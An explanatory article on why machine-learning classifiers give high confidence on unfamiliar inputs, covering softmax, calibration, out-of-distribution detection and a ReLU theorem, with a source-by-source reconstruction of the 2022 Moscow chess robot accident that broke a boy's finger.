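# Why machine-learning systems are confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and what the chess robot that broke a child's finger shows

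## The steps from camera image to grip, and the terms for them

In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at the Moscow Chess Open grabbed its seven-year-old opponent's finger and broke it. Four adults rushed in to free the boy, as the Associated Press reported in *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022). People who retell the story usually say the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. Monash Lens' *A robot breaks a seven-year-old’s finger* (2022) more cautiously offered this as "one explanation".

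The explanation describes a real weakness of machine learning, whether or not it is true of the Moscow robot. Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. A program fitted to photographs of chess pieces will name a piece for any photograph, even one of a finger, and will also give a number that most people would read as the chance that the name is right. That number can be very high for a picture unlike anything in the examples. If a robot arm acts on the wrong name, it moves because of that mistake. But there are several steps between the picture and the movement, and a fault in any of them can hurt someone.

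### One ordinary move

The example arm in this section is a hypothetical chess robot, not the machine from Moscow. It has a camera above the board, a classifier, a planner and a gripper. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, which here, ignoring colour, are the six types of piece: pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king. The camera looks down at a slant because chess pieces seen from straight overhead are almost impossible to tell apart, as Wölflein and Arandjelović point out in *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (2021). Most earlier chess robots avoided this problem by checking only whether each square was occupied, and by which colour, and working out the rest from the position one move earlier.

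After the opponent moves, the camera takes a picture. Software finds the corners of the board and cuts the picture into 64 crops, one per square. It then checks whether each square is occupied and discards the empty ones. Wölflein and Arandjelović needed this check because a crop tall enough to fit a queen often includes most of a rook on the square behind, so their piece classifier kept detecting pieces on empty squares.

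Now follow the crop of the square g1, where a knight stands. To the computer it is a grid of numbers. The classifier is a neural network, and its layers boil the grid down to a shorter list of numbers called features, each of which is high when some pattern is present, perhaps a curved edge or a notch. Nobody picks these patterns by hand; they come out of the training. The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. A formula called the softmax turns the six logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of those is the confidence. With made-up logits:

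| Class | Logit | After the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1.0 | 0.6% |
| Knight | 6.0 | 95.7% |
| Bishop | 2.5 | 2.9% |
| Rook | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| Queen | 0.0 | 0.2% |
| King | −0.5 | 0.1% |

The label is "knight" and the confidence is 95.7%. If the developer has set a threshold of 90%, the label passes, as do the labels for the other occupied squares. A chess program then receives the complete position and picks a move: knight from g1 to f3. The planner looks up the locations of those squares and the height and width of a knight, then computes a path that lifts the piece clear of the pawns in front of it. The gripper goes down, closes to the width of a knight, and carries the piece to f3.

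*An open-source reproducible chess robot for human-robot interaction research* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) describes a real machine similar to the example arm. It has an arm with a camera, an occupancy check, a piece classifier with twelve classes (six types in two colours), a chess engine and a motion planner. It also has a safeguard that the example arm lacks. If the recognised position breaks the rules of chess, the robot takes another picture, from a slightly different angle if necessary. If the opponent's apparent move is illegal, the robot halts and waits for an operator.

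The planner finally receives a short string of characters that gives the starting square and the destination, followed by marks for special cases such as a jump or a capture. The string doesn't include the classifier's confidence. The example arm works the same way. Once a label is over the threshold, the arm makes the same movement at the same speed whether the confidence is 91% or 99.9%.

Some newer arms do not have these separate steps. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a single policy, a model that turns camera images, and often an instruction, into robot movements. Their policy takes an overhead view, a view from the wrist, the positions of the joints and a sentence such as "Move the king from e4 to a5". It outputs 50 targets for the joints, and the arm carries out ten of them before the policy computes new ones from fresh images. The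 policy never produces a list of pieces, so there is no confidence in a piece to compare with a threshold.

### Confidence and calibration

Is a confidence of 80% really an 80% chance of being right? When it is, the classifier is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard example: of 100 answers that each come with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the classifier is overconfident. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

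$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of pictures, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin holds 800 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 92% of them are right, while a second bin holds 200 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 50% of them are right. The error is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.4 percentage points.

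Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. It is also a fairly weak property. At the start of a game, half the pieces on the board are pawns, so a classifier that ignored the image and always returned "pawn, 50%" would be perfectly calibrated on that position but useless for identifying pieces.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Any such count depends on which pictures are included. The training distribution is the range of inputs that the training examples come from, including how often each kind occurs. For the example arm, it might be photographs of one chess set on one board in one room, with no hands in them. An unfamiliar input (called "out-of-distribution" in the technical literature) is one of a kind that appeared rarely or never in the training data.

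A different chess set can be enough to make an image unfamiliar to a vision system. Wölflein and Arandjelović trained their system on computer-rendered images of one set. On new renderings of that set, it got an average of 0.15 squares wrong per board. On photographs of a physical set it had not been trained on, it averaged 9.33 wrong squares per board and got none of the 27 positions entirely right. The average fell to 0.11 after further training on two photographs of the new set in its starting position.

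A finger, unlike a strange knight, belongs to none of the six classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes shifted inputs, for which one of the classes is still correct, from inputs for which none is. Six positive numbers that sum to one cannot all be smaller than one sixth, so the example arm's confidence never falls below about 17%, even though all its answers on fingers are wrong. No adjustment of the numbers can therefore calibrate a six-class classifier on fingers. At best, a developer can hope that the confidence falls below the threshold.

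Adding a seventh class for "anything else" would not be an easy fix. As Rudner and Toner explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2024), the system would have to learn that class from examples too, and developers do not have data that represents everything that could fall into it.

Good calibration on familiar inputs doesn't show that a classifier's confidence can be trusted on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the developer of the example arm tests it on 10,000 crops from its own board, none showing a finger, and finds it very well calibrated. A different classifier could give identical answers on all 10,000, and so have the same measured calibration, but return "pawn, 99%" for every finger where the first returned "pawn, 30%". Only the second would send the gripper toward a child's hand. The correction methods that Guo and colleagues compare have the same limit, since, as they acknowledge, all of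 them assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

Ovadia and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant chosen on familiar data. It kept the calibration error low on slightly distorted images, but the error grew markedly as the distortions got stronger. When they gave handwritten-digit classifiers images that were not digits, most of the methods they tested still returned high confidence.

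Confidence can still be related to accuracy under shift without a guarantee, and calibration under shift has improved somewhat. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner between hospitals. Classifiers that started from a foundation model (a large model already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. For single models, it also helped to include unrelated photographs of textures when adjusting the confidence, though this often worsened calibration on familiar data. In all eight tasks, every picture still had a correct label among the classes, so the results apply to the strange knight but provide little evidence about the finger, which belonged to none of the robot's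 classes.

### Four failures that look alike from outside

If the example arm comes down on e4 while a child's finger is there, at least four different faults could have caused it, and an onlooker would see the same event in each case.

People usually explain the Moscow accident as a confident misclassification. In this account, the camera image includes the child's finger, the classifier returns "pawn, 97%", the score passes the threshold, and the arm grips the finger.

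Another possible error is an object not detected, where the finger is in the picture but nothing in the output corresponds to it. The occupancy check might report e4 as empty. Many systems instead use an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each a class and a score. A detector may draw no box around the finger, or draw one that a later step discards. Govind and Arandjelović (2026) describe a chess detector with such a step in *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN*. The step uses the rules of chess. Assuming no promotions, there can be only one black queen, so the software keeps the highest-scoring black-queen box and deletes the others. They note that this deletes a correct detection unless the true box outscores the false ones. A planner that receives no box for a region will usually treat it as free space.

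In other cases a better classifier would not help, because the finger was outside the frame, hidden under the arm or not there yet, and no sensor could have picked it up. The robot of Zhang and colleagues takes its picture after the player presses a button. In their test game the chess engine then generally searched for about five seconds, and a move of the arm took 7.33 seconds on average. A hand that enters during those seconds is not in the picture used to choose the move. The button is partly a safety measure, since it gives the player an explicit signal before the arm starts, but it only protects players who keep clear afterwards.

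Finally, the label can be correct but the action bad, which is common even with no person nearby. When Zhang and colleagues placed pieces in the centre of the corner squares, their gripper picked them up reliably. With the piece touching the edge of its square, it managed at least eight grips in ten in only 31% of the arrangements they tried. Kripner and Straka found that their simulated arm toppled the king in about a third of all trials, mostly after it had already gripped the piece. With a finger on the board, a detector could correctly report "hand" and the arm could still keep moving because nobody had written a rule to stop it.

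To classify an accident, an investigator would ask whether any sensor recorded the object, then whether the software detected anything at that spot, then whether the label was correct, and finally how the arm acted on it. The answers determine which repairs would help. A confidence threshold can catch a wrong label if the confidence is low, but it can't catch an object that produced no output or a hand that no camera covered, because neither has a confidence score. Failures are harder to classify when the system is a single learned policy that never produces a label, because misidentifying an object and choosing a bad action then look the same.

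Even careful commentators mix up these steps. Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor quoted by WYSU (2022) on the Moscow injury, thought that the robot was going for a chess piece and got the boy's hand instead. That would fit an arm that had no view of the hand, or one that labeled the hand correctly but had no rule for stopping. But Calo proposed programming the robot to tell a thumb from a pawn or a rook, which addresses a wrong label and could have helped only if a camera had the thumb in view.

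## What happened at the Moscow chess board

According to Michigan Public's *Are robots masters of strategy, and also grudges?*, Calo based his view of the accident on press accounts. Most other people who have explained it relied on little more than one short video and a few quotations from chess officials. These sources are enough to reconstruct most of what happened on the board, but they are much less useful for explaining why the gripper closed on a finger.

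### The capture on d1

The robot stood in the middle of a table and played on three chessboards at once. (Mitchell (2022), in *Chess robot breaks child’s finger in clear sore loser move*, mentions four games, but outlets that describe the video count three.) Assembly's *How to conduct a robot risk assessment* identifies the robot as a tabletop arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper. The accident happened on 19 July 2022, after the robot had reportedly played three matches that day, according to The Irish Times' *Chess robot grabs and breaks finger of seven-year-old opponent*. Its opponent was a boy named Christopher, whom the Russian news channel Baza described as one of Moscow's 30 best players under nine.

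A person usually captures a piece in what looks like one gesture, but an arm with a single gripper needs four steps. It grips the opponent's piece, drops it in a box beside the board, goes back to grip its own piece, and sets that piece down on the emptied square. After the second step, the captured piece is off the board and the capturing piece has not yet moved.

The boy seems to have replied during that gap. McGourty, in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger*, reported for the chess site Chess24 that the robot had removed a piece from d1 and that the boy recaptured there, forgetting that the robot still had to put its own piece on the square. The Medical Republic, describing the video, says he moved a rook along the back rank before the robot had finished dropping the captured piece into the box. The two descriptions are consistent, since d1 is on White's back rank and the boy presumably had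 the white pieces and slid a rook there. He could see the robot's move coming, but the robot had not completed it, so there was nothing on d1 to recapture yet.

Then the arm came down on the same square and caught his finger.

Officials said afterwards that the boy had hurried, but HuffPost found it hard to spot any particularly quick movement in the video. He moved early, but that doesn't mean he moved fast. Monash Lens passed on the explanation that the robot misinterpreted the finger when the child moved quickly. That explanation doesn't work if he moved at an ordinary pace, whereas an arm that was simply carrying on with its own move would have caught a slow hand too.

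The gripper held the finger for several seconds before a woman and then three men reached the boy, according to The Irish Times. The Washington Times (2022) reported that freeing him took about 15 seconds. Information Age's *Chess robot broke finger of child opponent* describes the robot's minders "frantically pushing buttons on a nearby tablet" as the robot held the boy. If this is right, the staff had no quick and obvious way to make the gripper let go. Doctors or first-aiders put the finger in a cast. The boy played again the next day, with volunteers writing down his moves, and finished the tournament.

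### What Lazarev, Smagin and Karjakin said

Bolding's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* quotes an interview that Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, gave to the Russian news agency TASS. Lazarev called the injury bad and said that his federation had rented the robot, which specialists had exhibited in many places for a long time. He said the operators had apparently overlooked something, and that the boy should have given the robot time to answer but "hurried, the robot grabbed him". He added, "We have nothing to do with the robot."

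Sergey Smagin, whom most outlets call vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, was more defensive. He said there were safety rules and the child had apparently broken them by not waiting. He called the accident a coincidence and the robot "absolutely safe". In Silicon UK's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Boy’s Finger*, he also guesses that the robot was trying to pick up another piece.

Smagin and Lazarev may be describing the same sequence, in which the boy moves, the robot starts its own move by lifting his piece off d1, and the boy moves again before the robot has finished. The Irish Times treats their accounts as different because Smagin began with the robot taking a piece and Lazarev began with the boy making a move.

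Lazarev and Smagin do seem to disagree about warnings. Lazarev said the organisers had told the children to wait until the robot finished, according to Information Age. Smagin said, "Apparently, children need to be warned." The only protection either man described was an instruction to a seven-year-old. Maria O'Sullivan, of Monash University's law school, told Information Age it was worrying that the robot didn't appear to have a safety mechanism, when even rudimentary machinery can sense that something is wrong and shut down.

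Smagin also said that this was the first incident in the robot's 15 years of playing people, The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022). This is weak evidence of safety. Smagin didn't say how many games the robot had played, so no one can calculate an injury rate from his claim. A count of injuries also leaves out near misses, and there was at least one well-known near miss. A machine can also go a long time without hurting anyone because its opponents keep their hands away.

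The grandmaster Sergey Karjakin blamed the accident on "some kind of software error or something". A 2012 article lists him among the past opponents of the machine that McGourty identifies as the one in Moscow, so he had some experience with chess robots. But his remark doesn't specify the error and could describe almost any fault other than a broken part.

In these quotes, no one says the robot mistook the finger for a chess piece. Smagin came closest, but a robot trying to pick up another piece may have been reaching for a real one while the finger was in the way.

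### How the finger became a chess piece

The claim appears in English-language coverage by 25 July, six days after the accident. InDaily's *Chess robot breaks opponent’s finger* (2022) said the video showed the robot "apparently mistaking the boy's finger for a chess piece". On the same day, Selbe (2022) wrote in Sports Illustrated's *Chess Robot Breaks Seven-Year-Old Child’s Finger* that the arm had mistaken the child's hand for a piece, with no "apparently". Selbe credits the BBC for a quotation from Lazarev but gives no source for the cause. Mental Floss' *'This, of Course, Is Bad'* also gives no source for its statement that the robot became confused and "sensed" that the finger was one of the pieces.

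The video doesn't show whether the robot mislabeled the child's finger as a chess piece or had no information about the finger at all. People understandably inferred a wrong label, because the gripper is there to close on chess pieces and it closed on a finger.

Monash Lens and Calo followed within the week. Calo was interpreting the same press coverage, so his version isn't independent confirmation, though his standing as a professor could make it look that way. He also prefaced his view with "I think".

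The strongest version came a year later, in MIT Technology Review's *As AI models are released into the wild* (2023). It profiles Sharon Li, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. AIPressRoom's repost, *As AI fashions are launched into the wild*, has evidently been through software that swaps words for synonyms ("models" has become "fashions"), so its exact wording is unreliable, but its meaning is still clear. It claims that the robot hurt the boy because it was too confident that his finger was a chess piece, and it treats the accident as a typical example of what Li wants to prevent. The repost doesn't present this as a quotation from Li and gives no evidence about the robot. A shorter MIT Technology Review profile of Li covers the same research but doesn't mention the chess robot.

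Changing "mistook" to "too confident" in the retelling made the claim much more specific without adding evidence for it. A sensor with no learned model could mistake a finger for a piece, for instance if it registered only that something was standing on a square. Overconfidence in the sense that concerns Li requires a model to give a camera image a high score and the robot to grip because of that score. Nobody has published evidence that either happened in the Moscow machine.

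### Kosteniuk's robot and its sensors

McGourty identifies the machine's designer as Konstantin Kosteniuk, a chess coach and inventor who is the father of former women's world champion Alexandra Kosteniuk. This is plausible because Kosteniuk's robot had been appearing in exhibitions in Moscow for over a decade, and The Moscow Times illustrated its report of the accident with a 2018 photograph of that robot playing several people at once.

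The most useful description of how that robot worked is in New Atlas' *'Chess Terminator' robot takes on former champ Kramnik in blitz match*, written in 2010, twelve years before the accident. According to the article, the robot was connected to the board and used sensors in the pieces to detect when someone moved one. The arm had no optical device. Its hand had three prongs that opened and closed around a piece.

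A robot like this has data on which squares are occupied and where those squares are, but no picture that it could misread. The data are enough for playing chess because the robot can work out which piece is on each square from the moves so far, like earlier chess robots that checked only which squares were occupied. But a hand resting on the board has no sensor in it, so the robot's data are the same whether or not a hand is there.

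Two incidents at a 2010 exhibition illustrate this. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was playing the robot at blitz, a fast form of chess, when he put a pawn down halfway between two squares. The robot froze for a while. Later, when the arm had paused, Kramnik held out his hand to offer a draw. The robot went on playing, and according to McGourty, Kramnik had to pull his hand back very fast.

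New Atlas describes the robot "very nearly taking off Kramnik's hand", which may be exaggerated. A reader commented under the article that this was "not even remotely true", and Chess in Translation says only that trying to shake hands could have been a serious blunder. But even in the mildest account, Kramnik reached into the arm's working space and the arm did not respond to him.

A sensing board and no camera would explain both episodes. The software would wait when a pawn sat between squares, because the board's reading would match no legal move, but it would not wait for an outstretched hand, which doesn't change the reading. The freeze alone is weak evidence that the robot had no camera, because a camera-based system might also stop at a misplaced pawn. The handshake is better evidence, but a robot with a camera could still ignore hands. The direct statement that the robot had no optical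 device is stronger evidence than either episode.

Kramnik also took a pause in the arm's movement to mean it was safe to reach in, roughly the mistake the boy made twelve years later.

People who played against such arms could find them frightening. *Chesska defends World Champion title for Robot Chess* (Mukhamedov, 2012) describes a Moscow match in which Kosteniuk's robot, by then called Chesska, beat an arm from the German manufacturer KUKA. In a warm-up, the grandmaster Alexander Grischuk played the KUKA arm and jerked back every time it made a move close to him. Jerking back helps protect a player, but a seven-year-old absorbed in recapturing a piece may not do it.

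The 2010 description may not have fully applied in 2022. If the robot was the same machine, at least its hand had changed, since New Atlas describes three prongs and Assembly describes a two-finger gripper. Someone who replaced the hand could also have added a camera. But sensing boards remained in use. Reshkov, Kmecl and colleagues (2025), in *Robotska sodelovalna aplikacija za igranje šaha*, built a new chess-playing arm around a commercial electronic board that detects the position of the pieces, so Kosteniuk had no technical reason to switch to cameras.

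The 2022 coverage contains no direct evidence about the machine's sensors. Mitchell, an electronic engineer, assumes that a camera detected the boy's piece, but gives no reason to think the robot had one and acknowledges that the cause was never made public. BusinessGhana's *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old's finger during tournament in Russia*, by contrast, notes that many industrial robots follow set paths without any means of noticing a person. Also working from the video, it infers that this one was designed only to identify and move chess pieces.

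No account of the accident quotes Kosteniuk, and BusinessGhana reported that it was unclear what explanation, if any, the robot's creators had given. The boy's parents had reportedly contacted the public prosecutor's office, or at least wanted to, but the coverage contains no findings from a prosecutor, a court or a safety inspector. The accident is also listed in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, as *Incident 241*. The entry is based on five press reports, gives the developer as unknown, and dates the accident to 21 July, which is when Baza's video came out. In its one-sentence description, the child reached onto the board before the robot had completed its move. This is close to McGourty's account and doesn't mention the robot mistaking anything for a piece. A program chose the entry's category, "lack of capability or robustness", from a fixed list, so the category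 is not a finding about the robot.

### Which failure each account implies

The published explanations point to different faults, and some fit more than one.

| Explanation | Kind of failure | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The robot took the finger for a piece (Selbe, Mental Floss) or was too confident that it was one (AIPressRoom's repost) | Wrong label | Weak: no source, and the confidence version needs a camera that nobody has documented |
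| The arm was completing its own capture on d1 (McGourty) | No sensor picked up the hand | Fairly strong: fits the video and the known design, but does not by itself explain the grip |
| The arm went to grab the piece the boy had just put down (The Washington Times) | Right about the piece, wrong action, and no awareness of the hand | Plausible: explains the grip, but rests on the video alone |
| The robot could identify pieces but not respond to hands (BusinessGhana) | Hand not detected if there was a camera, not sensed if there was none | Likely as far as it goes, but leaves the sensors open |
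| A software error (Karjakin) | Could be any of them | Too vague to test |

McGourty's account is the best of these because he identifies the machine, the square and the unfinished step, and relies only on robot behavior included in the 2010 description. Nerdist read the video in a similar way, with the robot's turn unfinished and the arm and the hand arriving at the same square. But Nerdist also noted that this doesn't explain why the robot grabbed the finger and held on tight. An arm setting a piece down should open its gripper, but Assembly and Information Age both describe a gripper that closed or clamped down.

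At least two possible explanations would resolve this difficulty, but neither is confirmed. The arm may have come down with its own piece already in the gripper, hit the boy's hand or his rook, and stopped before the gripper was due to open. His finger would then have been stuck between hard objects until someone released the arm by hand or from the tablet. That would fit McGourty's statement that the finger "got stuck".

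The other possibility is that the arm came to d1 to pick something up. The Washington Times interprets the video as showing that the boy put a piece on the square and the robot moved to grab it but got his finger instead. Smagin's remark about another piece is consistent with this. Mitchell suggests that the boy's sudden move may have set off a routine at the wrong time, sending the arm to lift a piece he was still holding. Mitchell's version involves a camera, but the same error could occur with a sensing board. Suppose the software checks after each capture whether the square is empty. When the boy's rook arrives on d1, the board registers a piece there, and the program treats this as a failed attempt to clear the square and sends the arm back. Every reading is correct and the arm grips in the right place, but the boy's finger is on the piece.

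So the robot may well have been reaching for a chess piece, as Calo thought, without any part of it labelling the finger as a pawn.

If the robot had only a sensing board, methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs would have had no image of the finger to work on. Mitchell and BusinessGhana propose more basic fixes: an infrared beam or a camera that stops the arm when something enters the playing area, or a limit on the arm's force. These fixes would have helped under almost any of the explanations, because they don't depend on telling a finger from a chess piece.

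A few ordinary records could settle most of this. A parts list or wiring diagram for the 2022 machine would show whether it had a camera and what the camera covered. The controller's log, if it kept one, would show which command the arm was carrying out when it reached d1, and whether the program issued that command before or after the boy moved his rook. A "place" command issued before he moved would support McGourty's account, while a new "pick up" command issued after the board registered the rook would support the account in The Washington Times. If there was a camera, its stored images and the software's labels and scores would show whether the software labeled the finger as a chess piece. Only a high score for a chess piece at the finger's position, followed by a command to grip there, would confirm the version in the profile of Li. A parts list showing no camera could rule that version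 out.

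## Why a classifier is confident about images unlike its training data

The Moscow robot may have had no camera, but the example arm does, and its classifier processes an image of a finger on the board the same way as an image of a knight, producing six logits. No training image showed a finger. Confidence does drop on some images unlike the training data, but the output formula, the training and the features can each raise it, and together they can raise it above 99%.

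### The softmax compares the pieces only with one another

For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax gives class $k$ the value

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}.$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. Suppose the crop with the finger produces these made-up logits:

| Class | Logit | After the softmax | After doubling every logit |
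|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 9 | 99.6% | 99.9993% |
| Bishop | 3 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| King | 2 | 0.09% | 0.00008% |
| Knight | 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Queen | 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| Rook | 0 | 0.01% | 0.000002% |

The arm's threshold is 90%, so "pawn" passes easily and the gripper can go down to collect it.

The other 0.4% is the sum of the values for the five other chess pieces. It is not the chance that the label is wrong, because the output has no value for a hand or anything else that isn't a chess piece. Even if the confidence fell to 60%, the remaining 40% would still be divided among those five pieces.

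The last column shows how little the confidence depends on the picture. Doubling every logit keeps the pieces in the same order but shrinks the probability left for the other five pieces from about 1 in 240 to about 1 in 140,000. Subtracting 100 from every logit changes none of the probabilities, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The pawn's value is $e^{9-3}$, or about 403, times the bishop's, whatever the other logits are. So a crop that matched all six pieces terribly, but the pawn a little less terribly, could get the same confidence as a perfect photograph of a pawn.

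The confidence is really an answer to a narrower question: if this crop shows one of the six pieces, how likely is a pawn? The chance that matters to the child is

$$P(\text{pawn} \mid \text{image}) = P(\text{pawn} \mid \text{image, some piece}) \times P(\text{some piece} \mid \text{image}).$$

If there were only a 1% chance that the crop showed a piece at all, 99.6% confidence that the piece was a pawn would mean about a 1% chance that the crop showed a pawn. An ordinary classifier estimates how likely the piece is to be a pawn, assuming there is a piece, but doesn't estimate how likely it is that there is one. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, add a separate model of how familiar the image is, which supplies the missing estimate.

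A classifier that has to choose one of six piece types can still be unsure. If all six logits were equal, each type would get a probability of about 17%, and the arm would stay where it was. For the classifier to be confident, something other than the forced choice has to make one logit much larger than the others.

### Training keeps making the logits larger

Training adjusts a network to lower a number called the loss. For a crop that shows a pawn, the usual loss is $-\log p_{\text{pawn}}$, which falls as the confidence in "pawn" rises. It reaches zero only at a confidence of exactly 100%, which no finite logits produce. A real pawn with the logits in the table would have a loss of about 0.004, and doubling the logits would cut that to about 0.000007.

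Once a network labels almost all the training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, as Guo and colleagues point out. It can do so by doubling the numbers in its last layer, which doubles its logits and changes none of its labels. The larger numbers apply to every new image too, so a picture of a finger that would have had a gap of 3 between its pawn and bishop logits now has a gap of 6, although the training images included no fingers.

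Their measurements on familiar images fit this account. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet (a later design) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its calibration error was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Late in the training of another 110-layer ResNet, the share of wrong labels on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on those images rose because the probabilities the network attached to its labels got worse.

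Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, as did networks trained with weaker weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these differences caused the poor calibration. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single constant, reduced the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A single constant can correct that much of the error only if the logits were all too large by roughly the same factor, as one would expect from a loss that keeps falling as they grow.

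This explains large gaps in general, but not why a finger would fall on the pawn side of one.

### Features that were no use for telling the pieces apart

The classifier's features also come from training, which favours features that distinguish the six types of piece. A crown distinguishes a queen from a pawn, and a notch helps to identify a bishop. Skin colour, a fingernail or the rest of a hand at the edge of the crop doesn't help to tell the pieces apart, so training doesn't favour features that detect them. If the network identifies a pawn as something short and smooth with a round top and no crown, a fingertip fits that description quite well.

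In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed images of dogs to a ResNet trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't take much knowledge of cats, and the features the network computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. A standard measure of how far an image's features lie from the training features was almost useless. Given one dog and one image from a familiar class, it ranked the dog as less familiar 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

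A network that learns a thousand classes might keep much more information about each image than one that learns three. To test this, Li and colleagues examined four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For each network, they trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features, using examples of both. Detectors in practice don't have examples of the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifiers could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder collections. No later calculation on the features can distinguish images whose features are the same.

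Only some of the information is lost. When Li and colleagues kept just the combinations of features that best detected one unfamiliar collection of images, the distance measure improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But in the vision transformer where they checked this, the combinations that helped with one collection made the measure worse at detecting others. A developer can't choose the right combinations in advance without knowing whether the next object on the board will be a finger, a sleeve or a coffee cup.

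A classifier may confidently label an image that shows little of the object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images with a program that made random changes and kept a changed image whenever a network gave it a higher score for some class than any earlier image. In fewer than 50 generations, the program produced patterns that LeNet, a network trained on handwritten digits, labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence, although no person would read them as digits.

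AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. When the program changed individual pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59% even after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. When it used a method that tends to produce regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of those patterns contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, or orange with the blue of water for a starfish. Some repeated the fragment many times, and deleting the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The copies apparently counted as more evidence for the object, even though they made the image less like it.

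Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides up the space of all possible images, not just the part that contains photographs. The region it labels "pawn" can be much larger than the part real pawns occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it is far from any real pawn. Meinke and Hein plotted an ordinary network's confidence on a toy problem with two classes. It was high everywhere except in a narrow strip along the border between the classes.

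Some of these images fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, which has a different design, to about a fifth of the images that the program had evolved to fool GoogLeNet. Adding a class for such images to the training made AlexNet much harder to fool, but not LeNet. Still, the program searched for thousands of generations to find these images, whereas nobody designed the child's finger to fool the chess robot. The images show that a network can be certain about nonsense, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary camera will capture something similar.

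### A theorem about images infinitely far away

A mathematical result gives a more general reason for confident nonsense, and people often cite it as though it covered every strange image. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of class $k$ on input $x$, and $\alpha x$ for the same input with every pixel value multiplied by $\alpha$. Under a mild condition, which normally trained networks almost certainly meet, the theorem is that for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

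$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty,$$

where $p_k(\alpha x)$ is the softmax value of class $k$ for the multiplied input.

If you multiply nearly any input by larger and larger numbers, the classifier's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

The proof groups inputs by which of the network's units pass their input on and which output zero. Within each group, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. There are finitely many groups, and each is a region of the input space with flat sides and no dents.

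Now travel outwards from zero in the direction of $x$. A straight line that leaves a region without dents can never come back into it. The journey therefore crosses only finitely many borders, and after the last one it stays in a single region for good. In that region the logit of class $k$ has the form

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where the list of numbers $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ gains on every other class at a steady rate, and its lead eventually exceeds any number. (The mild condition is that no two classes share the same $v_k$. Exact ties for the largest value are then so rare that "almost every $x$" takes care of them.) Since the softmax depends only on the gaps, the confidence goes to 100%.

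Suppose there are only two classes, and that along some line the pawn's logit is $0.5\alpha + 1$ and the knight's is $0.4\alpha + 3$. At $\alpha = 1$ the answer is "knight" with 87% confidence. At $\alpha = 20$ the two logits are equal, and at $\alpha = 100$ the answer is "pawn" with 99.97% confidence. The classifier becomes confident in "pawn" because the pawn's logit rises slightly faster with $\alpha$, even though the picture hasn't become any more like a pawn.

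Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing a gap by a constant doesn't stop it from growing without limit. Hein and colleagues also proved that a different type of network avoids the problem. Its units respond only near stored training examples, and when an input is far from all of those examples, the network spreads its confidence almost evenly over the classes.

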